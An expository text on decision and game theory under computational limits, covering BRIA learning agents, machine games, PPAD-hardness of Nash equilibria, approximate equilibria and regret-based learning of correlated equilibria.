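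*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both, because the choice can't change the contents. A BRIA that repeatedly faces the problem with a reliable predictor learns to take only the opaque box, as evidential decision theory recommends. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski defends the evidential view by arguing that agents whose expectations depart from it are open to a sure loss, but he admits that it leads to silly behaviour in the Troll Bridge problem.

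Another theorem extends the result for π to any payoffs that look random to the agent. Payoffs count as random, with given averages, if nobody with the agent's computing power can pick rounds in advance on which the payoffs average something else. A BRIA then earns at least the given averages in the long run, so it learns to treat remote digits of π like coin tosses, although every digit is fixed. The proof uses a hypothesis that promises slightly less than the average payoff. The agent chooses its test rounds using only its own computing power, so it can't test the hypothesis mainly in bad rounds, and the hypothesis's record rises.

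A BRIA needs slightly more computing power than its hypotheses. If the class of hypotheses contains everything a program can compute in time proportional to g(t), some BRIA for that class runs in time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q can grow extremely slowly. For example, time t² × log log t is enough for hypotheses that take time t². But no BRIA for the class can run in time proportional to g(t) if it has at least two options and estimates less than 1 in infinitely many rounds. If one did, the class would include a hypothesis that computes the agent's choice, recommends a different option, and promises 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it, which a BRIA cannot do.

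The auction adds so little time because it only has to find the highest bid. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld explained that logical inductors are much slower because they must find mutually consistent prices for many statements.

### Two BRIAs in a game

Two BRIAs that play each other can reach many outcomes besides Nash equilibria. A correlated profile is a probability distribution over pairs of actions, like the mediator's lottery in the game of chicken. It is strictly individually rational if each player expects more from it than she could guarantee herself with one fixed action. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such profile, and any classes of hypotheses, there are two BRIAs whose long-run play comes arbitrarily close to the profile. Conversely, if the classes include at least the simplest hypotheses, each player averages at least the amount she could guarantee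 herself.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. A player can guarantee herself 0.25 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is strictly individually rational.

The proof builds two agents that coordinate their play using random numbers that no hypothesis can predict. For example, both cooperate without testing hypotheses in 96% of rounds. In the remaining 4%, one agent tests a hypothesis while the other defects. Each agent spends 1% of rounds testing hypotheses that recommend cooperation and 1% testing those that recommend defection. Each agent always estimates that it will earn 0.7 and earns 0.735 on average, so neither overestimates. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 0.9 earns only 0.25 in each test, because the other agent defects too. Its record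 falls by 0.65 each time, so the agent has grounds to reject it. By testing less often, the agents can cooperate in a share of rounds as close to 100% as one likes.

These two agents cooperate because neither has ever tested defection against a cooperating partner. In the better-known folk theorem for repeated games, players cooperate because anyone who defects will suffer retaliation later. That threat doesn't affect a BRIA, which tries to maximise only its reward in the current round. Unlike programs that cooperate by proof, the two agents don't inspect each other's code.

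BRIAs might not cooperate without such careful arrangement. Oesterheld told Filan that a BRIA playing an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because the two always do the same thing and both earn more when they cooperate. This fails if some hypotheses can defect at times unrelated to what the other agent does, for instance by basing their choice on a random number that only one agent sees. Such a hypothesis sometimes earns the payoff for defecting alone. Other versions of the paper derive Nash equilibrium under assumptions of this kind. In Oesterheld's experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, although the hypotheses were simple and couldn't coordinate with those of the other agent.

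The criterion alone therefore does little to help an economist predict play, since it allows mutual cooperation, mutual defection and much in between. Oesterheld replies that further rules can be added, such as letting hypotheses request tests at coordinated times, which might make cooperation more likely. The paper left open, among other questions, whether BRIAs' long-run frequencies of play converge to Nash or correlated equilibria.

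### Slow learning and short sight

A guarantee about the limit doesn't constrain how the agent performs in the first billion rounds. Under the allowance schedule above, the tenth hypothesis on the list would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to collect 0.5 from allowances alone. If the agent already earns 0.5 by some other method, the tenth hypothesis would have to wait that long for its first test, even if it were much better. More generous allowances would bring the test forward, but they would also allow more tests of bad hypotheses. Oesterheld likewise told Filan that speed depends on how soon the agent funds the right hypothesis and how much it explores otherwise.

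A BRIA also never stops exploring. It must occasionally follow hypotheses that have done terribly, in case they were only unlucky, even if they recommend something disastrous. A logical inductor can test a new trader with little risk by giving it a few cents, because small bets barely move the prices, but an agent can't take a small fraction of an action. BRIAs are therefore better suited to many small decisions than to a few large ones.

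The criterion also ignores how a choice affects later rewards. A BRIA learns to take a blue box that gives a high reward now, even if taking it reduces rewards for the next 1,000 rounds. When decisions come in separate episodes, the analyst can treat a plan for a whole episode as a single option. For a continuing process, Oesterheld suggested to Filan that hypotheses could bid on the total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and receive the money as those rewards arrive. A hypothesis with a good long-term plan would then have to bid less, since a bad hypothesis might win a later auction and ruin the plan. Oesterheld thought the results would probably carry over but had not worked out the details.

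*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) places BRIAs in an older line of research that handles long-term consequences differently. In the 1980s, John Holland designed learning systems in which simple rules bid for the right to act, and Eric Baum's later "Hayek machine" gave the rules strict property rights. In such a market, the winning rule pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, collects any immediate reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. A rule that leaves the world in a good state can sell it for more, so in equilibrium each rule bids what the current state is worth, including its future rewards. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also propose dividing the state into separate goods, so that a rule has to value only the goods it uses. They offer this as a direction for research and don't prove that such a market meets the BRIA criterion.

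## Nash equilibrium when thinking is costly

An economist who predicts a Nash equilibrium assumes that the game has one, that the players can find it, and that they will play it. Nash's theorem guarantees only the first, and only in games where thinking doesn't lower a player's payoff. If computation lowers payoffs even slightly, a game may have no equilibrium. Even when an equilibrium exists, finding it may take far too long. Limits on memory can also create equilibria that wouldn't exist among players without those limits.

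### A game that loses its equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both players 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass turn this into a machine game, where each player chooses a program and the program's complexity is subtracted from her payoff. A program that always makes the same choice has complexity 1, and one that randomises has complexity 2.

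This version has no equilibrium. Suppose Rowena's program randomises. Before costs, it earns an average of what rock, paper and scissors would each earn against Colin's program, so at least one of the three does as well as the mixture. If she always plays that action, she loses nothing and saves 1. The same goes for Colin, so in an equilibrium both programs would have to make a fixed choice. But then a player who isn't winning can switch, at no extra cost, to the action that beats the other's. The argument still works if randomising costs only a millionth more than a fixed choice.

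Rock-paper-scissors can also lack an equilibrium when the charge is for long computations rather than for randomising. Suppose that the first 10,000 steps of computation are free, further steps reduce the player's payoff, and programs get their randomness by tossing fair coins. A program that always stops within T tosses plays rock with probability m/2ᵀ for some whole number m, which can never equal 1/3. A program can get exact thirds by tossing twice, playing rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads, and starting again after two tails. But there is no limit on how many times it may have to start again, so it sometimes runs past the free steps. Against any opponent, some fixed choice earns at least as much and avoids the charge, so neither player would use a program that can run past the free steps in equilibrium. Both programs would therefore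 play slightly uneven mixtures, and since the only equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors is exact thirds, this version has none.

If a program gives up after 5,000 pairs of tosses and plays rock, an opponent who always plays paper gains only about one part in 10³⁰¹⁰. Similarly, if randomising has an extra cost c, neither player can gain more than c by abandoning the even mixture. A tiny cost therefore destroys the exact equilibrium but leaves an approximate one. Halpern and Pass think such costs help to explain why champions at rock-paper-scissors don't randomise evenly. A player's choices need to look random only to an opponent who will do a limited amount of calculation.

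### Limits that leave an equilibrium in place

Halpern and Pass also find conditions that guarantee an equilibrium, such as free randomisation. If players choose from a finite list of programs, each program can be treated as an action, with its running cost subtracted from the payoffs. This gives an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when players can randomise over the programs with any probabilities at no cost. In rock-paper-scissors, each player picks one of the three fixed programs with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of −1. With an infinite list, an equilibrium may not exist even with free randomisation, for instance if a longer program always does slightly better.

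Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, study players who can't use certain strategies. One example is Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Q-learning considers only fixed choices, so two Q-learners playing rock-paper-scissors have no equilibrium. If programs that learn best replies all stop changing their strategies, they must be at an equilibrium, so these two can never both stop.

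Other limits still leave the game with an equilibrium. Suppose Rowena has to play rock at least half the time. In equilibrium she plays rock with probability 1/2, paper with 1/6 and scissors with 1/3, while Colin plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with 2/3. Against his mixture, paper and scissors each earn her an average of 1/3 and rock loses 2/3, so she plays rock only as often as she must. Against hers, rock and paper each earn Colin 1/6 and scissors loses 1/3. The restriction loses her an average of 1/6 per game, but an equilibrium still exists because any average of two permitted strategies is also permitted, a condition that Nash's fixed-point proof needs. The Q-learner's strategies don't meet this condition, since an average of "always rock" and "always paper" is a random choice, which it isn't permitted.

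In games with several stages, that property isn't enough. For example, suppose a robot turns left or right at each of two junctions it can't tell apart, and succeeds if it turns the same way both times. "Always left" and "always right" both succeed, but a robot that tosses a coin at each junction succeeds only half the time. An average of two best replies is therefore not always a best reply, and the fixed-point proof fails. Bowling and Veloso give a zero-sum game between limited players in which each has a strategy with the best worst case, but these strategies don't form an equilibrium. They also prove that equilibria still exist in three general classes of games and player limits.

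### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of finding an equilibrium by comparing it with the end-of-line problem. In this problem, a town has 2¹⁰⁰ houses, each numbered with 100 binary digits. Given any house number, one short program returns the next house on the street, if there is one, and another returns the previous one. House 0 has a next house but no previous one, so a street begins there. The task is to find another house where a street begins or ends.

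The street that starts at house 0 must end at some house. No house has two previous houses, so someone walking from house 0 can never return to a house she has already passed, and the town is finite. In a town of eight houses, the street might run from 0 to 5, 3 and 6, while 1, 4 and 7 form a loop and 2 stands alone. The answer is then 6, where the street ends. In the large town, the walk could take nearly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and nobody knows a method that finds an end quickly in every town.

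PPAD is the class of search problems that a fast program can translate into this one. It includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, because the classic Lemke-Howson algorithm follows a path of this kind, which may be exponentially long, to an exact equilibrium. In the mid-2000s, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved the converse for games with more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it for two. A fast program can translate any end-of-line problem into a game whose equilibria reveal an end. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. (With three or more players, the probabilities may be irrational, so the result concerns very accurate approximations.)

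*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) outlines how such translations work. The streets become paths through a cube with many dimensions. A function f shifts every point of the cube noticeably, except near the ends of the paths, so finding a point that f leaves in place means finding an end. The search for such a point is then turned into a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice's mixed strategy represents a point a and Bob's a point b. Alice does best when a matches b, and Bob does best when b matches f(a), so both do best only if a = b = f(a). In one dimension, with f(x) = 1 − x/2, both would choose 2/3.

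The difficulty of computing an equilibrium matters even if players never compute one deliberately. They might reach one through imitation, bargaining or trial and error, but a computer could simulate any such process whose steps are simple enough. If the process always reached an equilibrium quickly, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023), a paper on a more tractable relative of Nash equilibrium, notes that certain cryptographic assumptions rule out such an algorithm, and treats this as strong evidence that PPAD-hard problems are intractable.

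Some results for games with many players need no unproved assumption. If 100 players each have two actions, every player's payoff table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Aviad Rubinstein proved that, for some fixed margin of error, any method of finding even an approximate equilibrium must look up a number of payoffs that grows exponentially with the number of players. He and Yakov Babichenko later proved a similar bound on how much information players must exchange if each starts with only their own payoffs.

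### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. Halpern and Pass point out that if switching programs subtracts slightly more than ε from a player's payoff, an ε-approximate equilibrium becomes an exact equilibrium of the machine game. People who dislike changing their habits may therefore stay in an approximate equilibrium.

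In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a way to compute approximate equilibria of two-player games with N actions each. Their proof starts from an exact equilibrium, which they don't need to compute. They draw k actions at random from each player's mixed strategy and have the player use each action in proportion to how often it was drawn. If k is proportional to (log N)/ε², the draws are very likely to represent the original strategies well enough that neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Some approximate equilibrium therefore uses at most k actions per player, so the algorithm tries every pair of lists of k actions until it finds an approximate equilibrium.

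This takes time N^(O(log N/ε²)), where the O allows for a constant factor. For a fixed ε, this is called quasi-polynomial time because it grows faster than any fixed power of N but much more slowly than an exponential. It is still impractical because, with 1,000 actions and an error of 0.1, ln N/ε² is about 690 even without the constant factor, and each player has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ lists of that length.

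Quicker methods give weaker guarantees. In one of them, Row starts with any action i, Column finds a best reply j to i, and Row finds a best reply k to j. Row then plays i and k with probability 1/2 each, and Column plays j. Row plays the best reply k at least half the time, and Column's j is a best reply whenever Row plays i, which is also at least half the time. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, neither player can therefore gain more than 1/2 on average by switching.

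Researchers gradually brought the guarantee down to 0.3393, where it stayed for fifteen years, and then to 1/3. In *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Li and Li (2026) lowered it to about 0.3095 with an algorithm they developed using OpenAI's Codex. Getting below 1/3 was a long-standing open problem, but the result does little to help predict what players will do, because a player who can gain nearly a third of the range of payoffs by switching strategies has a good reason to switch.

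Aviad Rubinstein showed that a fast algorithm probably can't achieve a small error. He translated an end-of-line problem of size n into a two-player game with roughly N = 2^√n actions each, so that even an approximate equilibrium reveals an end. Since n is then about (log₂ N)², 2ⁿ steps amount to about N^(log₂ N) steps in terms of the game's size. For some fixed error, the method of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is therefore close to the fastest possible if the end-of-line problem really takes about 2ⁿ steps, an assumption called the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD.

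Golowich (2026) extends the bound in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, showing that the method also remains nearly optimal when the error ε shrinks as the game grows, so its dependence on 1/ε² is unavoidable. The proof uses a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD, which is roughly the claim that the problem stays hard in large, simple games even if a fixed share of the players may be far from their best replies. OpenAI proved that conjecture later in 2026.

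*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns a game G into a larger one where the average payoff is always close to 0. Unless the players' strategies encode an approximate equilibrium of G, every player can get close to 1 by deviating. If the hypothesis holds, then for some fixed number of players no fast algorithm can ensure that even 1% of them are within 0.99 of their best payoff.

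### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT and not the end-of-line problem, was refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above 0. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), an OpenAI algorithm reduces the exponent to about n log log n/√(log n).

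PPAD-completeness never depended on the hypothesis. The new algorithm also speeds up the end-of-line problem, because a 3-SAT formula can express the statement "this house is an end" using a number of variables proportional to the size of the two programs. But as Deng and colleagues observe, the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD originally allowed for savings of logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the new algorithm saves no more than that. Without this allowance, the hypothesis would now be false if n measured the size of the programs.

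Aviad Rubinstein's bound is even safer. As stated in Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), it fails only if someone solves the end-of-line problem in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for some constant δ above 0, such as 2^(n^0.99). Dividing the exponent by √(log n) is too small a speedup to break the bound, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

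Other bounds did lose their support. In 2015, Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein used the ordinary hypothesis to show that it takes about N^(log N) time to find an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best available. Golowich's paper also relied on this hypothesis for a bound on free games, in which a referee asks two cooperating players independent questions.

A weaker assumption can replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which says that no algorithm solves logical formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−δ)), for any constant δ above 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis. The paper proves that a lower bound on running time obtained by translating 3-SAT into another problem usually still holds under it, with a slightly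 smaller exponent. For a translation that turns a formula of size s into a game with N actions, where N is about 2^√s, as in the result on total payoffs, the theorem still rules out any algorithm that runs in time N^((log N)^(1−δ)).

| Result | What it assumes | The assumption in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete | Nothing | – |
| With n players, even an approximate equilibrium takes exponentially many payoff lookups | Nothing | – |
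| For some fixed error, a two-player approximate equilibrium takes about N^(log N) time | Exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD | Open |
| The method of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is nearly optimal for shrinking errors | The same hypothesis, and PCP for PPAD | Open; proved |
| An approximate equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff takes about N^(log N) time | Ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis | False, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis supports a slightly weaker bound |

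### Equilibria that limits create

Even when players can easily find an equilibrium, they may not play it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the only classical equilibrium outcome is for both players to defect in every round. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither can gain by cooperating in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Yet in experiments, people often cooperate.

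Suppose the game lasts five rounds and uses Halpern and Pass's payoffs. In each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and −3 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets −5. If Rowena and Colin both play tit for tat, they get 15 each over the five rounds, but a Rowena with unlimited reasoning could get 17 by cooperating four times and then defecting.

Now suppose both players use finite automata with at most four states. An automaton's current state is its only record of how far the game has gone. While Rowena cooperates, Colin's tit for tat cooperates too, so her automaton gets the same input after every round. If it were in the same state in rounds 2 and 4, it would also be in the same state in rounds 3 and 5, so it couldn't defect in round 5 without also defecting in round 3. The same argument applies to any two rounds, so cooperating four times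 and then defecting requires five different states.

With only four states, Rowena can't do it. Defecting any earlier loses her more than it gains. She gets 5 for the defection, but in the next round she gets −5 if she cooperates and −3 if she defects again. Her total over the two rounds is at most 2, compared with 6 if she had cooperated. Two tit-for-tat automata, which need only two states each, are therefore in equilibrium. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, so with the cap there are at least two predicted outcomes instead of one.

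Neyman's 1985 result shows that cooperation can survive much looser caps on memory, under which players have enough states to count the rounds. In these more complicated equilibria, players follow an elaborate prearranged series of moves, which uses up the states they would need for counting, and they punish anyone who departs from it. A cap on memory can help sustain tit-for-tat, but in Ariel Rubinstein's 1986 model of the infinitely repeated game, a penalty for each state stops tit-for-tat from being an equilibrium.

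One objection is that this flexibility makes the theory empty. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that an analyst can turn any computable combination of strategies into an equilibrium by making the alternatives costly enough. An explanation based on costs therefore needs separate evidence about those costs. For example, if people cooperate because they find it hard to keep count of the rounds, cooperation should break down sooner when a screen shows how many remain.

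### Are hard games rare?

PPAD-completeness concerns the hardest games of each size, and most games that economists analyse are small or have a special structure. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it uses. If two players have ten actions each, there are about a million possible pairs of supports, and a computer can check them all by solving a set of linear equations and inequalities for each pair. With fifty actions each, there are about 10³⁰ pairs, which is too many to check. But if one player's gain is always the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly even with thousands of actions.

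Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng acknowledge in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that their results don't necessarily make games hard to solve in practice. But they also prove that the problem stays hard when small random errors are added to the payoffs, so a slight change to a hard game won't necessarily make it easy. How often people face such games remains an open question, since a game close to a disguised end-of-line problem may not resemble a market or a negotiation.

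An analyst studying a particular game can try to solve it. If ordinary software finds an equilibrium in a second, PPAD-hardness is no reason to reject that equilibrium as a prediction, though the players may lack the software or the payoff table. If the best available software fails, the analyst needs some other reason to expect the players to find an equilibrium.

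## Correlated equilibrium reached by learning

Players who can't compute a Nash equilibrium may still reach a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by disobeying a mediator's private recommendation. They can do this without a mediator or any theory of one another, by playing the game many times and shifting towards actions that would have served them better in the past. The equilibrium then describes how often each combination of actions occurs over many rounds, but it doesn't predict any single round.

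### A system of linear inequalities

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the mediator's probabilities, so a computer can find one by linear programming. For two players with fifty actions each, the program has 2,500 unknown probabilities and 4,900 inequalities, which ordinary software can easily solve. Finding a Nash equilibrium by checking every pair of supports is infeasible at this size. Halpern cites a 1989 result by Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel that a fast algorithm can decide whether some correlated equilibrium gives every player at least a given payoff, but that a fast algorithm for the same question about Nash equilibria would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

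In 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, solving what Huiberts calls one of the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). The number of arithmetic steps needed to compute a correlated equilibrium now depends only on the size of the payoff table, not on how many digits the payoffs have. This changes little for correlated equilibrium, because the problem was already easy when the table fits in a computer's memory, and the new algorithm doesn't help when the table is too large to fit.

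With 100 players and two actions each, the program has only 200 inequalities but 2¹⁰⁰ unknowns. Such a game may still have a short description, for instance if each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. In 2008, Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed how to find a correlated equilibrium of many such games quickly. They work with the dual problem, which has 200 unknowns and 2¹⁰⁰ inequalities, without listing all the inequalities. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues point out in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) that the method needs each player to have a manageable number of actions.

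Linear programming doesn't explain how players reach an equilibrium, because it requires someone who knows everyone's payoffs to set all the probabilities together. A learning rule has to work for each player separately.

### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed a rule that takes one sentence to explain: stay with your last action, or switch to another with a probability proportional to how much better you would have done by always making that replacement. Suppose a player has just played j in round t. For every other action k she calculates

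D(j,k) = (1/t) · Σ [u(k, b) − u(j, b)],

where the sum runs over the past rounds in which she played j, and b is what the others did in each. If D(j,k) is positive, it is her regret for playing j instead of k, and she switches to k with probability D(j,k)/μ. Otherwise she doesn't switch to k. The constant μ is large enough that she always has some chance of staying where she is.

In the game of chicken, μ = 4 is large enough. The table shows one possible run in which both drivers dare in the first round. It lists each driver's regret for their latest action and the resulting chance of switching.

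| Round | Row | Column | Row's regret | Row switches | Column's regret | Column switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dares | dares | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | yields | yields | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 3 | dares | yields | 1/3 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | dares | yields | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After round 1, each driver has earned 0 and would have earned 2 by yielding. In this run both switch. Each earns 6 in round 2 but would have earned 7 by daring, so each has an average regret of 1/2 over the two rounds. In round 3 only Row switches. She has now dared twice. Yielding would have gained her 2 in round 1 and lost her 1 in round 3, so her regret is (2 − 1)/3. Column has yielded twice, and daring would have gained him 1 in round 2 and lost him 2 in round 3, so he has no regret. After round 4 Row has no regret either, and both drivers repeat the same actions forever. They have reached a Nash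 equilibrium, though in other games play may never converge.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player follows the rule, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The routine half of the proof shows that the frequencies approach this set exactly when all regrets fall to zero. If z(j,k) is the share of rounds in which Row played j and Column played k, then Row's D(j,q) is the sum over k of z(j,k) · [h(q,k) − h(j,k)], which is the expression in the definition of correlated equilibrium with its sign reversed.

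The other half shows that regrets fall. The reason is easier to see in a stricter version of the rule. Suppose Row's regret is 1 for yielding and 2 for daring. Under this version, she yields with probability 2/3 and dares with probability 1/3, so that 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2. If daring would earn x more than yielding in the next round, this adds 2x/3 on average to her total regret for yielding and subtracts x/3 on average from her total regret for daring. Weighted by the current regrets of 1 and 2, the two changes cancel, whatever Column does. The sum of the squared totals therefore grows by at most a constant per round, and regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

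This version works against any opponents, but the player has to solve a system of equations in every round. The simple rule is guaranteed to work only if the other players follow it too or behave in similarly unsophisticated ways. To use it, a player needs only her own payoffs and a running total for each pair of actions. Hart and Mas-Colell also describe a variant for players who see only their own past payoffs and don't know what game they are playing.

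The chance of staying put is essential. Suppose two people each win 1 if they choose the same side of the road, and they start on different sides. If regret always made them switch, they would swap sides in every round and never end up on the same side.

The theorem guarantees only that the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria, which may be large. Learners can't settle on the mediator's lottery for chicken that gives each driver an expected payoff of 5, because every regret is strictly negative there. Before the frequencies converged to it, both drivers would stop changing their actions and repeat one combination in every later round. An analyst who predicts that lottery must therefore still assume a mediator.

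### Why ordinary regret is not enough

A player's swap regret after T rounds is

max over φ of Σₜ [u(φ(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where φ replaces each action with an action of the analyst's choice, which may be the same one. Ordinary regret allows only replacements that turn every action into the same one. If every player's swap regret is at most R after T rounds, the frequencies of play form an approximate correlated equilibrium in which nobody can gain more than R/T.

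Vanishing ordinary regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing to a fixed action before she hears her recommendation. In the notation of the first section, player 1's condition is

Σⱼ Σₖ p(j,k) · [h(j,k) − h(q,k)] ≥ 0 for every q.

A correlated equilibrium requires the inner sum to be non-negative for each recommendation j separately. This is equivalent to the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium when each player has two actions, as in chicken, but the two conditions differ in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose both players choose rock in the first round, paper in the second and scissors in the third, then repeat the cycle. Every round is a tie, so each player averages 0. Playing any single action throughout against this sequence would also average 0, so neither player has ordinary regret and the frequencies are a coarse correlated equilibrium.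 But a player who had replaced rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock would have won every round. Her swap regret is 1 per round, so the frequencies are not a correlated equilibrium, and a player who noticed the pattern would deviate from it.

Coarse equilibria can even include dominated actions, which always pay less than some other action. Suppose ties in rock-paper-scissors pay each player 0.3, and a fourth action works exactly like rock but pays its user 0.1 less. If both players go through the same cycle but use this inferior rock instead of rock, each averages (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.27, while no fixed action would average more than 0.1. The players therefore have no ordinary regret, even though they use a dominated action a third of the time.

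### How many rounds it takes

With n actions, a good learner brings ordinary regret below ε per round after about (log n)/ε² rounds. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's 2007 method for swap regret takes about n(log n)/ε² rounds. With a million actions and ε = 0.1, ordinary regret takes roughly 1,400 rounds and swap regret takes roughly 1.4 billion.

In 2023, two groups independently found a way to avoid the factor n. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, take any learner that reaches an ordinary regret of ε in M rounds and run d copies of it at different speeds. The fastest copy updates every round, the next updates every M rounds and treats each block of M rounds as one long round, and the slowest updates every Mᵈ⁻¹ rounds. Each copy restarts after M updates. In every round, the algorithm plays an equal mixture of the d copies' strategies.

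A copy's mixture is constant between updates, so no swap can earn more than playing the best single action in each period between updates. The copy earns within ε of the best single action for each of its full runs. Its swap regret is therefore at most ε plus the difference between these two benchmarks. The period between updates at one speed is a full run at the next faster speed, so when the differences for all d speeds are added, the intermediate benchmarks cancel, and the total is at most 1 if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Averaged over the copies, swap regret is at most ε + 1/d after Mᵈ rounds.

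Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, use nearly the same algorithm and bound the number of rounds by (16(log n)/ε²)^(2/ε), where the exponent grows as the error ε shrinks. For a million actions and an error of 0.1, this is about 10⁸⁷, so the older method is far better. The new method is better when the actions are extremely numerous and the error is large. With 2¹⁰⁰ actions and an error of 0.5, it needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, while the older method needs more than 10³².

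No algorithm can avoid this steep growth. Peng and Rubinstein proved that swap regret per round stays above a constant multiple of 1/log T until T is roughly n/ε², so halving the error can require squaring the number of rounds. Dagan and colleagues' lower bound is somewhat weaker, with an exponent of ε^(−1/3).

With these algorithms, two players who know only their own payoffs can find an approximate correlated equilibrium, for any fixed error, by exchanging a number of bits that grows as a power of log n. To find an approximate Nash equilibrium with a small enough error, they must exchange nearly n² bits.

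All these bounds hold even against hostile opponents. Learning is faster when everyone uses the same suitable method, because each player's opponents then change gradually. According to *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games* (2025), hostile opponents can raise a learner's total ordinary regret to the order of √(T log n). If all players instead use a method that gives extra weight to the latest round, the total grows only as log⁴ T. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) gives a swap-regret rule that brings the players' average play within a multiple of (log T)/T of a correlated equilibrium, even if nobody knows in advance how large the payoffs can be.

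### Games with too many plans

In a game with several stages, such as poker, a strategy is a plan for every situation that could arise. A player with 100 yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰⁰ plans. The 2023 algorithms can still find an approximate correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed error. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that learners can't do much better. If d measures the size of a player's problem and the permitted error shrinks as a power of 1/d, some of these games require exponentially many rounds, even for a learner with unlimited computing power. It is still unknown whether a method other than learning can compute such equilibria quickly.

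For another class of games, they showed that finding a correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. In these games, as in Aviad Rubinstein's, Alice tries to match Bob's point and Bob tries to match f of Alice's point, so a Nash equilibrium gives a fixed point of f. In a correlated equilibrium, each point recommended to Alice only has to be an average of values that f takes at her recommended points. A set with this property needn't contain a fixed point. For example, if f(x) = 1 − x, the set {0, 1} has the property, but the only fixed point is 1/2. Such sets might therefore seem easier to find than fixed points.

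Anagnostides and colleagues rule this out for sets of limited size. The idea, which is clearest for cycles, is to replace f with a slow version that moves each point x a small fraction of the way towards f(x). A short cycle of the slow version must stay within a tiny region, where f shifts every point by almost the same amount. The steps around a cycle add up to zero, so this shift must be almost zero, and every point in the cycle is nearly a fixed point of f. For general sets, the proof uses several speeds at once.

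Their hardness result extends to games with simpler payoffs, where each player's options satisfy a list of linear constraints. At moderate accuracy, the extension relied on the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI proved in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Correlated equilibrium thus has a computational advantage only when each player has few actions or large errors are acceptable.

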